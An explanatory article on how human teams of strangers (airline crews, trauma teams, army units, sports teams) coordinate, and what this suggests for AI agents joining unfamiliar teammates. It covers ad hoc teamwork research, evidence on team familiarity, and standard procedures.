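# What AI agents can learn from human teams of strangers

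## What does an agent have to work out when it joins a team of strangers?

An ad hoc team is one whose members must work together immediately, without having trained or planned together. Airlines schedule pilots who have never met to fly together, and hospital staff who respond to an emergency may not know one another. Researchers have observed such flight crews since at least the 1980s. Computer scientists began studying ad hoc teams in the 2000s, with an agent (a robot or a program that chooses its own actions) as one of the strangers. The ad hoc teamwork problem is to build one agent that cooperates well with teammates it has never met and cannot change.

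*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) uses a bicycle accident to introduce the problem. A cyclist falls in a park in a foreign country and is badly hurt, and the few people nearby rush over. One person should call an ambulance, another should check that the cyclist is breathing, and a third should look for a doctor or a police officer. The helpers all want the same thing, but they have never met, they don't all speak the same language, and none of them knows which job is theirs.

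Each helper first has to find out what the others can do, because the best role for each person depends on who else is there. Someone with first-aid training should tend to the cyclist unless one of the others is a doctor, in which case the first-aider should do something else. Helpers also have to find out who knows what, such as whether anybody has the right phone number. Predicting what the others will do next is harder, partly because it depends on what they see. If one helper pulls out a phone, the rest may assume that an ambulance is on its way. Finally, helpers have to decide whom to rely on. Stone and colleagues say little about this, but it is a major topic in research on human teams. In *Trust Development in Swift Starting Action Teams*, Wildman, Shuffler and colleagues write that the growth of trust is often critical to whether a new team works.

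Working all this out takes time. In *Hands-on time during cardiopulmonary resuscitation is affected by the process of teambuilding*, Hunziker, Tschan and colleagues (2009) measured how much in a situation similar to the park accident. They analysed 99 teams of three doctors, each treating a simulated patient whose heart stops. Teams were randomly assigned to have either all three doctors in the room beforehand, or one there and the other two arriving when called. Over the first three minutes, the teams that formed on the spot gave 93 seconds of heart massage or defibrillation, compared with 124 seconds for the others. Their doctors also gave fewer commands (3.8 against 6.8 on average), and across all teams each extra command was associated with about 4.6 more seconds of treatment. Sorting out who does what doesn't explain the whole difference in treatment time, because the doctors who came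 late had also missed the patient's history.

Those doctors at least had a profession in common. Many human ad hoc teams have more than that: they have roles, meaning sets of duties that belong to a position, whoever happens to fill it. McKinney, Barker and colleagues (2004), in *The role of communication values in swift starting action teams*, gave a name to teams of well-trained strangers who perform from the moment they start. Zijlstra, Waller and Phillips (2012), in *Setting the tone*, list four features of a swift-starting team:

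- its members are competent and know their work environment;
- they work under evident time pressure;
- the roles are stable while the people in them change;
- the tasks are complex and interdependent, so that nobody can finish alone.

Their example is the crisis team at the Port of Rotterdam. It always has a fire captain, a police captain and a medical adviser, but who fills those roles depends on who is on shift. Some of them may have met before. The bystanders in the park are an ad hoc team but not a swift-starting one, because they have no set roles. Strangers can infer from a role roughly what its holder can do and probably knows. They can infer less about how that particular person will act, since trained people in fixed roles still behave in widely different ways, as Zijlstra and colleagues point out.

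### Who is new to whom

The helpers in the park are all strangers to each other, so they have no shared habits to fit into, and they are all guessing about each other at the same time. Genter, Stone and Laue (2015) describe a similar situation for robots, a soccer contest in which 23 organisations took part and the robots had to play together without arranging anything first.

A single newcomer to an established group does not know the group's habits, and may not even know what the group is trying to do. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) considers an agent in this position, and credits Melo and Sardinha with dividing its job into identifying the task, identifying how the teammates behave, and planning a response. Early work assumed that the agent already knew the task and how its teammates behaved, so it only had to plan. In hospitals, the group can tell the newcomer what is happening.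 *Human factors in resuscitation* describes simulations in which three nurses face a cardiac arrest and a doctor joins them later, and notes that arriving professionals need to be told the situation. Briefing them takes up the attention of people who are busy with a patient.

The evidence on whether a newcomer hurts the group is mixed. In *Adaptive Team Performance* (Bedwell, 2019), student teams twice ran a simulated emergency waiting room, sorting patients by urgency. Between the rounds, 15 three-person teams swapped one member for someone who had done the same simulation in another team. They improved by 0.13 points on average, while 15 teams that kept the same members improved by 1.87. The gap is large, but there were few teams, and with Bedwell's statistical controls it is significant only on a one-sided test. But *Membership Matters* (Arrow and McGrath, 1993), a study of 22 small groups,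 found that groups with a temporary "guest" performed better.

Several newcomers can also enter together, and they may know each other. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse where lifting a box takes three robots, some from company A and some from company B. Copying an agent that is good at joining alone may not work in such cases, as a small game in the paper shows. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. The established players choose 1 at random a third of the time. If a lone newcomer joins two of them, its choice makes no difference. If it chooses 1, the team wins when both others choose 0, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If it chooses 0, the team wins when exactly one of the others chooses 1, which also has probability 4/9. Now suppose two newcomers join one established player. If both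 follow the same random rule, the team still wins at most 4/9 of the time. If they agree that one always plays 1 and the other always plays 0, the team wins whenever the third player chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time.

These cases overlap when people arrive at different times, a setting that *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (2024) addresses. The last helper to reach the cyclist may join a group that formed only two minutes earlier but is already something like an established one.

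### The 2010 challenge and its test

Stone and colleagues challenged their field to create an autonomous agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate" with teammates it does not know, on tasks to which every member can contribute. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) describe three assumptions behind this challenge. First, the team does not coordinate beforehand, so its members have not trained together or agreed on roles. Second, the agent cannot reprogram its teammates, although its actions may influence them. Third, all members share a goal, though some may also have private ones. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that most researchers have made this last assumption stricter than necessary by giving the agent and all its teammates the same reward.

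The challenge came with a test for comparing two candidate agents. The test needs a set of tasks, a way to score them, and a pool of possible teammates. Every agent in the pool must be competent, meaning it belongs to at least one team from the pool that can be expected to reach a minimum score on any of the tasks. The test then goes as follows.

1. Pick a task at random.
2. Draw a team of two or more agents from the pool, such that the team can be expected to reach the minimum score.
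3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put the first candidate in the empty place, run the task, and add the score to that candidate's total. Do the same for the second candidate, with the same teammates and the same task.
5. Repeat with new tasks and new teams. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc team player, for those tasks and that pool.

If $B^-$ is the team with a member missing and $d$ is the task, each round adds the score $s(\{a_0\} \cup B^-, d)$ to candidate $a_0$'s total and $s(\{a_1\} \cup B^-, d)$ to candidate $a_1$'s. Both candidates get the same teammates and task, so a strong team raises both totals and a hard task lowers both. After enough rounds to average out luck, any gap must come from how the two candidates play with the teammates they were given. The test therefore measures the joiner, even though every score is a team's score. The candidates may know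 the pool in advance, but not which of its members they are about to meet. A squad that had trained together for years might beat every team in the test, but the test isn't meant to measure that.

The test ranks two candidates without showing whether either is any good, and both could be worse than the member who was removed. Recording that member's score as well would settle this, but the procedure does not include this step.

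Raw scores are also hard to interpret, because a low score may reflect either a poor joiner or a weak teammate. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for running such experiments, follows the same outline as the 2010 test, with teammates that the agent never met in training, but divides each score by an estimate of the best that any partner could achieve with that teammate. An agent that scores nine points when the best possible is ten gets 0.9, while one that scores twelve when the best possible is twenty gets 0.6. The best possible score is hard to estimate. *JaxAHT* first estimated it by training a separate partner with each teammate alone, but agents trained with many different teammates sometimes beat the estimate.

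Stone and colleagues describe the difficulty of the test along three dimensions borrowed from research on human teams. The first is the teammates: what they can do and sense, how they decide, whether they learn, and whether the joiner can talk to them. The second is the team, including its size, how alike its members are, and whether they can see each other's actions. The third is the task, where the most important factor is probably how closely the members must coordinate. People who can divide a job and work separately need to know much less about each other than people carrying a heavy box down the stairs together.

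Stone and Kraus solved one of the easier cases the same year. Two agents take turns pulling the arms of a three-armed slot machine. One knows what each arm pays on average. The other doesn't, can reach only the two worse arms, and always pulls whichever has paid best so far. The first agent must choose between pulling the best arm and giving up some money to show its teammate which of the other two is better. The best choice can be calculated because the teammate follows a fixed, known rule, but people in the park are less predictable.

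### Briefings, mental models and conventions

Human teams can make strangers more predictable by holding a briefing, a short talk before the task in which members settle the plan, who does what and how they will communicate. Taken strictly, the 2010 challenge rules this out, because the joiner can't arrange anything before the task begins. Research on flight crews and research on ad hoc teamwork therefore cover somewhat different situations, and a result from one may not carry over to the other, even if people and programs are alike.

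A briefing is supposed to give members a shared mental model, which is a similar understanding of the task, the roles and what each member will do next. Bedwell, drawing on earlier work, says this model can cover the equipment, the task, the way the team interacts, and the teammates. To measure the part about the task, Bedwell asked members to rate how strongly each piece of the work depended on each other piece, on a scale from −4 to 4, and correlated their answers. The average correlation was 0.42 in the teams with a replaced member and 0.32 in the intact ones, a difference well within chance. So differences in shared understanding of the task do not explain why the intact teams improved more. The idea of a shared mental model is plausible and very widely used, but it should not be assumed to explain every familiar team's success.

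Some tasks have several equally good answers, so understanding the task isn't enough to tell an agent which one its teammates will choose. The team then needs a convention, an arbitrary way of doing or signalling something that works only if all members use it. The standard example is a lever game from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), set out in full in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022). You and a stranger each pick one of ten levers, nine marked 1 and one marked 0.9. If you both pick the same lever, you receive the amount on it, and otherwise you get nothing. Partners who had practised together would settle on one of the nine and collect 1 every time. Two strangers who each pick among the nine at random will match one time in nine, for an average of about 0.11, so they should both take the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands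 out. An agent that has learned a favourite lever with its old partner will do badly with a new partner, and *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) notes that separately trained agents aren't guaranteed to end up with compatible conventions.

### What counts as evidence of transfer

Many of the newest AI teammates are language-model agents, programs in which a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) plans, uses tools and exchanges messages to carry out a task. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends ad hoc teamwork to such agents by testing whether they can adapt to one another in ordinary language, without an agreed protocol. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Two agents from different companies may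 therefore run on much the same model, and their success together would be weak evidence that either could work with a real stranger.

A mechanism from human teams transfers if someone has shown that it improves results in a team that includes an AI agent. A study of human pilots cannot show this, and neither can an AI system that uses something like a briefing, unless it was also tested without one. The comparison must change only the mechanism and keep the agents and tasks the same. For a claim about strangers, the teammates must also be new to each other.

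Comparing a team of three different language models with three copies of the best one can be misleading. The mixed team might do worse because it coordinates badly, or just because two of its models are weaker. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each mixed team with the average of what its three models score when each works with two copies of itself. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average, though most scored higher on the basic tasks. Scores also depended on which model had which role, so a fair comparison must hold roles fixed as well. This comparison doesn't test any remedy. To find out whether briefings transfer, one would run the same six teams with and without a briefing and measure how much the 3.3-point gap shrinks.

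## How much worse do teams perform when their members are new to each other?

Team familiarity is how much a team's members have worked together before. In most studies of trained teams, people who had recently worked together did better than strangers. It is hard to say how much better, because familiar teams usually have other advantages. Their members may have practised more recently or be more experienced, and in sport a coach may keep picking them because they are good. The benefit doesn't seem to keep growing the longer a team stays together. In one simulator study, military crews that stayed together indefinitely made more small mistakes than crews put together for a short time.

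### Flight crews in a simulator

A well-known result comes from *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3* (Foushee, Lauber and colleagues, 1986), a study of tiredness done for NASA. Twenty volunteer airline crews flew a complete trip in a simulator, which was routine until an unexpected mechanical fault gave them a lot of work. Half of the crews flew it two to three hours after finishing three days of busy short-haul duty, and the other half flew it after at least three days off. The crews who had just finished duty were more tired, but an expert observer rated them significantly better on several points that matter for safety. They also talked to each other more.

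The likely explanation is the way airlines schedule pilots. Isegoria, a blog, quotes the researchers as reasoning that most of the crews coming off duty had just flown together for three days, while the rested crews generally had not flown together recently. The researchers therefore compared the crews again by whether the pilots had recently flown together. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aircraft accidents in the United States, reports that the familiar crews performed significantly better and, in particular, made fewer serious errors. Harvard Magazine, describing what appears to be the same experiment, presents it as evidence that even highly skilled people need practice together.

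This result is more convincing because the familiar crews were mostly the tired ones, so whatever helped them must have outweighed their tiredness. If they had also been the rested crews, nobody could tell whether familiarity or rest had helped.

Familiarity may not be the cause, though. The tired pilots had also just had three days of practice at flying, while the rested pilots had been away from the controls for at least that long. Separating the two explanations would require tired pilots who had spent those three days flying with someone else, and only a minority of the ten crews can have been in that position. The study also compares a few days together with none, so it can't show what happens to crews who fly together for years.

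### First flights in the accident record

The NTSB looked for the same pattern in 37 real accidents from 1978 to 1990 that it had investigated in depth and blamed at least partly on the crew. It knew whether the captain and first officer were on their first flight together in 16 of these accidents, and they were in 7. It knew whether they were on their first day together in 15, and they were in 11, including the 7 first flights.

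Whether 7 out of 16 is a lot depends on how many ordinary flights are first flights. To estimate this, the NTSB asked four airlines how long their crews stayed paired on average in one month of 1993. If an average pairing lasts $n$ flights, about one flight in $n$ is a first flight. At one major airline, pairings lasted about 36 flights, so 2.8% of flights were first flights. At a small passenger airline, they lasted between nine and ten flights, which gives 10.5%. The other two airlines fell in between.

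Suppose the right figure is 10.5%. Out of every 1,000 flights, 105 are then first flights and 895 are later ones. The accidents divide 7 to 9, so the accident rate on first flights, compared with the rate on later flights, is

$$\frac{7/105}{9/895} \approx 6.6.$$

With 2.8% instead, the same calculation gives 27. Crews on their first flight together would therefore have accidents between 7 and 27 times as often as other crews.

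These are very large effects, but they rest on 16 accidents. Treating the 16 as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 70% for the share of accidents on first flights. Investigators may also have been more likely to record that two pilots were new to each other when they thought it had mattered. If so, the other 21 accidents, where this information is missing, would mostly involve familiar crews. The table shows how the answer changes under different assumptions about those 21, including the extreme one that none was a first flight.

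| Share of accidents that happened on first flights | Accident rate on first flights relative to later ones, if 10.5% of flights are first flights | The same, if 2.8% are |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (7 of 16, as recorded) | 7 times | 27 times |
| 20% (low end of the interval) | 2 times | 9 times |
| 70% (high end of the interval) | 20 times | 81 times |
| 19% (7 of 37, if none of the missing ones was a first flight) | 2 times | 8 times |

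First flights look more dangerous in every row. In the last row, however, a doubling could easily be chance, because the 95% interval for 7 out of 37 starts at about 8%, below 10.5%. The figures for ordinary flights are also shaky, because they come from a single month, three years after the last accident, and from four airlines that may have scheduled pilots differently from the airlines that had the accidents.

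Flights by new pairs may differ from other flights in other ways too. Captains often take the controls on a first flight with a new first officer, and the captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, so the NTSB checked whether the real problem might have been captains flying while inexperienced first officers watched. Where it was known whether the pair had flown together before, 5 of the 12 accidents with the captain flying were on first flights, compared with 2 of the 3 with the first officer flying. That doesn't fit the explanation, although the numbers are tiny. Inexperience is harder to rule out. More than half of the first officers in the review were in their first year in the job, and new first officers haven't yet met most of the captains, so first flights will include more than their share of beginners.

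A later study makes the accident evidence look weaker. In *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*, Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues examined 50 major accidents from 1991 to 2010. Of the 46 with the relevant information, 25 happened on the first day of the crew's current trip. Of the 24 crews whose history was known, 11 (46%) had never been on a trip together before, close to the earlier 44%. (The paper's conclusion mistakenly gives 54%, the share who had flown together before.) Boss and colleagues concluded that low familiarity may raise accident rates, but they had no figures for ordinary flights to compare with.

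Unlike the 1994 review, they included accidents for which investigators had not blamed the pilots, and these can serve as a rough control group. If strangers crash because they coordinate badly, new crews should be more common in accidents that pilots helped to cause than in accidents with purely mechanical or other causes. But the share of first-day crews was almost exactly the same in both groups (p = 0.92), and the share of crews on their first trip together did not differ significantly either (p = 0.48). The second comparison covers only 24 accidents, so it could have missed a moderate effect, but it should have had some chance of detecting a sevenfold one.

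The first-day figure may not be surprising. The first day is half of a two-day trip, so if most trips are that short, about half of all accidents would happen on a first day even if familiarity made no difference.

The accident record therefore gives some support to the simulator result, but the multiples of 7 and 27 are not reliable estimates of familiarity's effect. The risk is also very small. Boss and colleagues counted 51 major accidents in about 139 million departures, or one in 2.7 million. If 10.5% of flights are first flights and 44% of accidents happen on them, a first flight is about four times as risky as the average flight, with one major accident in about 650,000 first flights.

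### What sports results add

Sports teams play far more often than airliners crash, and every match has a score. Researchers can therefore look for much smaller effects.

Foushee's *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet* reports a study in which Jones (1974) tried to predict how well professional teams did from the skills of their players. Skill predicted 90% of team effectiveness in baseball but only 35% in basketball. Jones explained the difference by saying that basketball depends heavily on teamwork and on how the players get on. This makes sense, since much of a baseball game consists of one pitcher facing one batter, while basketball players constantly pass, block and move in response to each other. But the remaining 65% in basketball also includes luck, coaching, and whatever the skill statistics of the time failed to capture, so familiarity could only be one part of it.

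Mukherjee, Huang and Neidhardt (2018), in *Prior shared success predicts victory in team competitions*, tested something closer to familiarity. For every pair of players in a team, they counted the matches that the two had won together in earlier seasons, going back up to about ten years. They then averaged over all the pairs. If $w_{kj}$ is the number of wins that players $k$ and $j$ share, and the team used $N$ players in the match, its prior shared success is

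$$S = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{k} \sum_{j \neq k} w_{kj}.$$

If the first and second players in a team of three have won 30 matches together, the first and third 10, and the second and third 20, the team's figure is the average, 20. A star who has just arrived from another club shares no wins with the other players and so lowers the average.

Mukherjee and colleagues then asked whether the difference between two teams' prior shared success helped predict the difference between their scores. They allowed for the players' average skill and, in the four professional sports, each team's general strength. They also included Dota 2, an online battle game in which teams win by destroying their opponents' towers and then their base. The table shows how much of the variation in results their model explained before and after they added prior shared success.

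| Competition | Matches | Explained without prior shared success | Explained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball (NBA, 2013–14) | 1,315 | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| Football (English Premier League, 2013–14) | 380 | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| Cricket (Indian Premier League, 2013) | 74 | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Baseball (Major League Baseball, 2013) | 2,422 | 6.4% | 10.5% |
| Dota 2 (one week, 2011) | 4,357 | 0.9% | 2.3% |

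Teams with more shared wins did significantly better in all five. Shared wins improved predictions only slightly, except in cricket, which had by far the fewest matches. In basketball, each additional shared win was associated with 0.126 more points. Winning teams averaged 24.7 shared wins per pair and losing teams 17.2. That gap corresponds to about one point, while the average winning margin in the league was about eleven.

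Even this modest effect may not come from familiarity, because the measure counts only the matches that teammates won together. Two players who have lost fifty matches together count the same as two who have never met. Mukherjee and colleagues chose wins because they thought success makes people better at remembering what worked and more willing to share it. But players who have won a lot are also likely to be good, and the skill measures were rough. None of the three used for basketball significantly predicted the score difference, even before shared success was added to the model. Shared wins may therefore reflect skill that those measures missed.

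Allowing for each team's general strength removes only some of this problem. The remaining variation is between matches played by the same team, and a team's figure varies because its line-up changes. When injured regulars miss a match, the reserves who replace them have fewer shared wins and are usually worse players as well.

The comparison between sports also fits poorly with Jones's explanation. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, a shared history improved prediction more in baseball (from 6.4% to 10.5%) than in basketball. If basketball depends more on teamwork, we would expect the opposite. Either a shared history helps for reasons mostly unrelated to moment-to-moment coordination, or the measure partly reflects something else, such as the quality of the players.

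Dota 2 teams are the closest to ad hoc teams, since they form for a single match. Prior shared success had a clear effect in Dota 2, but the model that included it still explained only 2.3% of the variation. People who won together one week and played together again the next may be friends who chose each other, in which case they would differ from strangers in more than familiarity.

### Keeping army units together

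In sport and aviation, people mostly change teams between tasks. Armies also have to replace members of units that are still working, and they have long argued about how to do it. Charles Ardant du Picq, a French colonel, claimed in 1868 that four brave strangers would not attack a lion, but four less brave men who knew and trusted one another would. For most of the twentieth century, the US Army nevertheless moved soldiers in and out of units one at a time, as their careers required. *Forging the Sword* (Towell, 2004) reviewed the evidence when the Army was about to start keeping combat units intact for about three years.

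The most ambitious earlier trial was COHORT (Cohesion, Operational Readiness, and Training), a 1980s programme. Recruits trained together from the start, then joined officers and sergeants in a company meant to stay together for three years. Between 1982 and early 1989, researchers from the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research observed 94 COHORT companies and battalions and 60 ordinary ones, and conducted 37,000 survey interviews.

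The researchers found that junior soldiers in COHORT companies had closer ties to each other than those in ordinary units. They didn't like their comrades any more, but they knew them better and had made more of their friends inside the unit. They also tended to have more confidence in their leaders, though this difference was smaller and less consistent. The ties between soldiers weakened somewhat over the life of a unit but stayed stronger than in ordinary units.

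The researchers did not measure whether the stable units became better at their jobs. The Army's training command collected results, but tests of individual skill couldn't measure how well a unit worked together, and the command did not score group exercises in a way that allowed comparison. A panel overseeing the programme had recommended that researchers not try to measure whether more cohesive units held up better in battle. After seven years, the Army had very little evidence about whether soldiers who stay together fight better, though it had good evidence that they know each other better.

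Most opinions were favourable. Battalion commanders who had one COHORT company among their ordinary ones generally thought it was tactically better. One complained about its untidy quarters and excessive fraternising, but said that in an alert it was "always the first to move out". Its privates had the vehicles loaded by the time their sergeants arrived, while soldiers in the other companies waited for instructions. One would hope for this from people who know each other well. But the commanders knew which company was which, and not all of them were neutral. Soldiers in one COHORT company told researchers that their commander refereed sports matches so he could make calls against them.

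The comparison had other weaknesses. COHORT companies had advantages besides stability: they received extra soldiers to make up for expected losses and did not have to supply drivers for senior officers. They were also less stable than planned, which would have led the trial to understate any benefit of stability. Officers kept rotating through them, and divisions could still move soldiers between their own units. In combat units, these internal moves outnumbered moves in and out of the division by about 2.7 to 1, and armoured and mechanised COHORT units had as many of them as ordinary units did.

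Comparing armies at war also can't settle the question, because they differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any single policy. Supporters of stable units often pointed to the Second World War, in which German soldiers fought stubbornly alongside men they knew, while the Americans sent replacements to the front one by one. Towell argues that German cohesion had other sources too, and that American units fought effectively despite constant turnover, both in that war and, until other problems damaged morale, in Korea and Vietnam.

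Towell also points out that stability could help even if familiarity played no part. A new soldier is usually a stranger and less well trained, so a unit that keeps receiving beginners has to keep repeating basic lessons, while a stable unit can move on to harder ones. Bedwell's student teams suggest that a newcomer can harm a team even when training isn't the problem, since the people swapped in were not beginners.

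### When familiarity stops helping

The clearest evidence against keeping crews together comes from the US Air Force. Barker, Clothier and colleagues (1996), in *Crew resource management*, studied crews of the KC-135, a tanker that refuels other aircraft in flight. Nine were fixed crews, whose members flew together indefinitely. The other eight were formed crews, put together for a short time, as most airline crews are. All flew the same simulated mission, which included an emergency, while trained observers counted their errors.

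The fixed crews made 4.4 minor errors per mission and the formed crews made 2.6. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time if the policy had no effect. The two groups did not differ in major errors or, according to the observers, in how well they worked together. Barker and colleagues suggest that performance may decline when crew members get too used to each other.

This is thin evidence for such a decline. Only one of several measures showed a difference, and it was the least serious one. Making several comparisons raises the chance that one will come out significant by luck. Still, the result counts against the view that more time together is always better, because on that view the fixed crews should have been clearly ahead.

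It also contradicts the NASA study less directly than it first seems to. Foushee, Lauber and colleagues mostly compared pilots who had just spent three days together with pilots who had no recent experience of each other. Barker and colleagues compared a short time together with an indefinite one. Both results could be right if people gain a lot from their first few days together, gain little after that, and eventually become careless. Berman, Down and Hill (2002) described a similar pattern in professional basketball, where the gains from shared experience levelled off or reversed. No single study of flight crews has followed the same people from their first flight together to their hundredth, which would be needed to show how performance changes over the whole period.

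People who know each other well might do worse because they stop saying things. A pilot who knows a colleague's habits may skip a check or a spoken confirmation because it seems unnecessary, and usually it is. This is a guess, since the tanker study contains nothing on this point. A better-known explanation is groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what can happen when members of a close-knit group stop passing on information that would upset the agreed plan. Foushee applied the idea to cockpits and noted that crews may ignore a warning either because they get on badly or because they agree too much. If groupthink is the reason, a stranger would be useful because they haven't yet learned what the group prefers not to discuss. That would also fit Arrow and McGrath's finding that small groups did better with a temporary guest.

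COHORT had a different drawback. Because the soldiers in a stable company were so close, one soldier's complaint about an officer quickly became everybody's. They also grew impatient with repeating exercises they had already mastered, and some of their leaders had nothing harder to teach them. Towell regards these as good problems to have, and in a sense they are, since they came from soldiers who wanted to be better at their work. But a close team can resist its leaders more effectively than strangers can, so an organisation that keeps people together also needs leaders who can handle them.

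### Why the size of the effect is still unknown

None of the studies of working crews and units ran a clean test, which would take people with the same skill, training and recent practice and randomly assign them to work with a familiar partner or a stranger. Instead, airlines' schedules determined which pilots had just flown together, coaches decided which players stayed on the team, and the Air Force and the Army decided which units to keep intact. In each case, the people who stayed together may already have differed from the others. In sport, coaches also break up losing teams faster than winning ones, so long-standing teams will tend to be good even if staying together does nothing for them.

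The simulator studies were also small. Barker and colleagues found a difference in minor errors of a little over one standard deviation, which is more than the typical spread between crews of the same kind. With 17 crews, a difference has to be about that large for a standard test to detect it. Half a standard deviation would still matter to an airline, but a study needs about 64 crews in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Small studies therefore miss many real effects, and the effects that reach significance tend to look bigger than they are.

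There is no reliable number for how much worse teams of strangers perform. The evidence best fits a real but limited drop in performance, mainly in the first hours or days, at least for people who are already well trained. The studies offer little evidence about untrained people, such as bystanders in a park. The drop should also be larger when members must constantly adjust to each other, but the results from baseball and basketball do not clearly show this.

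Keeping the same people together may not be the best way to reduce the performance loss that comes from working with strangers. Leedom and colleagues compared the results of three studies of military aviators. Two tested standardised training in specific teamwork behaviours, and one tested "battle rostering", which means assigning the same people to fly together so that they get to know each other. They concluded that the training produced better coordination and performance than the rostering did. Because this comparison is across separate studies, other differences between them may explain part of the gap. But if the conclusion holds, two strangers who have learned the same way of working can do better than two colleagues who have simply spent more time together.

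## How do standard roles and procedures let strangers start work at once?

Training can partly replace familiarity, because people learn what a colleague will do before they know the colleague. Much of this training covers standard operating procedures, which are written sequences of actions and spoken calls that everyone trained for a role carries out in the same way. Airlines rely on them heavily, and regulators publish detailed advice on what to include in them.

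### Two pilots who have never met

Suppose a captain and a first officer first meet when they report for a flight. In *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes what their airline should already have settled. The guidance isn't compulsory, and each airline can write its own version.

Someone has to decide which of the two pilots will fly, and the rest of the division of labour follows from that. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path. The pilot monitoring watches the path and the systems, calls out anything going wrong, and steps in if necessary. Airlines used to call the monitoring pilot the "pilot not flying", a name the FAA's *AC 120-71A* (2003) rejected because it left out the most important part of the job.

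At the gate, the pilots set the switches from memory in a fixed order. One programs the flight computer and the other checks the entries independently. The captain then calls for the short before-start checklist, which covers the most important items they have just dealt with. One pilot reads out each item, and the other looks at it and replies with its actual position. If the item is "Autobrake", the reply might be "RTO", the setting for a rejected take-off. The FAA discourages replies such as "set" or "checked", which a pilot could give without looking. The pilot leading the checklist then announces that it is complete.

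The timing is standard too. A good cue for the before-take-off checklist is a definite event, such as reaching a point 2,000 feet short of the line where aircraft wait to enter the runway. If the airline only asked for the checklist at some time during taxi, pilots would fall back on personal habits, which a stranger doesn't know. If an interruption makes the pilots lose their place, they start that part of the list again. If they swap jobs, one hands over control aloud and the other accepts it aloud. The captain's briefing then mainly has to cover that day's details, such as the weather and the runway.

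*On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures* (Degani and Wiener, 1994) lists six things a procedure should specify: what the task is, when to do it, who does it, how, in what order, and what feedback to give. When these are settled, each pilot can predict the other's next action from the role alone. The first officer may not know whether the captain is patient or easily distracted, but knows which call comes next and how to answer it.

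Standard calls also make mistakes easier to notice. If the monitoring pilot reports that the aircraft is slightly too high on approach, the pilot flying should answer "correcting" and then correct it. After two calls with no response, the monitoring pilot may take control, using words the airline has also chosen in advance. If the pilots had no agreed reply, silence could mean that the pilot flying had heard and was busy, or was unconscious.

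According to Degani and Wiener, the airline industry trusts its procedures so much that it believes an airline could replace a pilot in mid-flight with anyone else qualified for that seat, and the flight would continue smoothly. This is very close to the 2010 test for ad hoc agents, in which a newcomer replaces a randomly chosen team member. But Degani and Wiener only reported the industry's belief and didn't test it.

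Accident figures give only indirect support for standard procedures. Lautman and Gallimore, whose work Degani and Wiener cite, studied 93 accidents between 1977 and 1984 that destroyed jet aircraft. The most common crew-related factor was deviation from basic procedures (33%), followed by poor cross-checking by the second crew member (26%). As with first flights, the danger is hard to judge without knowing how common deviations are on flights that land safely. The procedure itself may also be bad. At one airline, the marketing department wanted captains at the cockpit door in time to say goodbye to first-class passengers, so first officers had to do most of a two-person checklist alone.

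Procedures probably replace much of what familiarity provides, but not all of it. The Air Force's short-term tanker crews did at least as well as crews who always flew together. But there is limited evidence in the accident record that pilots' first flights together are somewhat riskier than later ones, which they would not be if procedures made pilots fully interchangeable.

### A gun team from three platoons

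Soldiers use drills in a similar way. The U.S. Army's *Battle Drills*, a chapter from an older handbook, defines a battle drill as a collective action that soldiers carry out rapidly, without deliberate decision-making. Drills cover common situations that a platoon or smaller group may face. They need few orders from the leader and are the same throughout the Army.

Suppose three soldiers from different platoons have to form a medium machine gun team. The Army's current manual, *Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* (2024), gives each position its own duties. The gunner fires the gun and keeps it working. The assistant gunner watches where the rounds land, corrects the gunner's aim, keeps a spare barrel ready, and takes over at once if enemy fire hits the gunner. The ammunition bearer guards the rear during firing and, on the move, stays close to the gunner's right. These habits help the soldiers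 work together. For example, a gunner who has to carry ammunition carries it on the back, where the assistant can reach it without stopping the gun.

The words are standard as well. A gunner who is unsure of part of an order asks the leader to "say again" that part, and the leader replies "the command was" and repeats it. A leader who has made a mistake says "correction" and gives the right version. When the gunner can't hear because of noise or distance, the leader extends fingers to show how many metres to shift the fire. For a shift of nine metres to the right, the leader shows five fingers and then four.

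The leader still has to decide where to put the gun, what to fire at, how fast, and when to stop so that advancing soldiers can pass safely. The manual also leaves some things to each unit, which could cause trouble for the three strangers. The senior member who leads the team is the gunner in some units and the assistant gunner in others, so two of the soldiers could each believe that they are in charge, or that the other is. The markings on the spare barrels can also cause confusion, because they are only a convention. In the manual's example, the oldest barrel has two strips of green tape and the newest has none.

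A manual describes how the Army intends its teams to work, which isn't evidence that mixed teams work as well as established ones. Towell argues that American units fought effectively despite constant turnover. That is consistent with standard drills helping, though many other things could explain the units' effectiveness.

### Designing roles for people who keep changing

Leadership seems harder to standardise than loading a gun, because so much depends on the leader. In *Dynamic Delegation*, Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006) studied how a trauma unit at the Shock Trauma Center in Baltimore standardises leadership. The center treats more than 7,000 patients a year, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A team forms when a patient arrives and usually lasts between 15 minutes and an hour. Klein and colleagues interviewed 33 staff and watched teams at work for about 250 hours.

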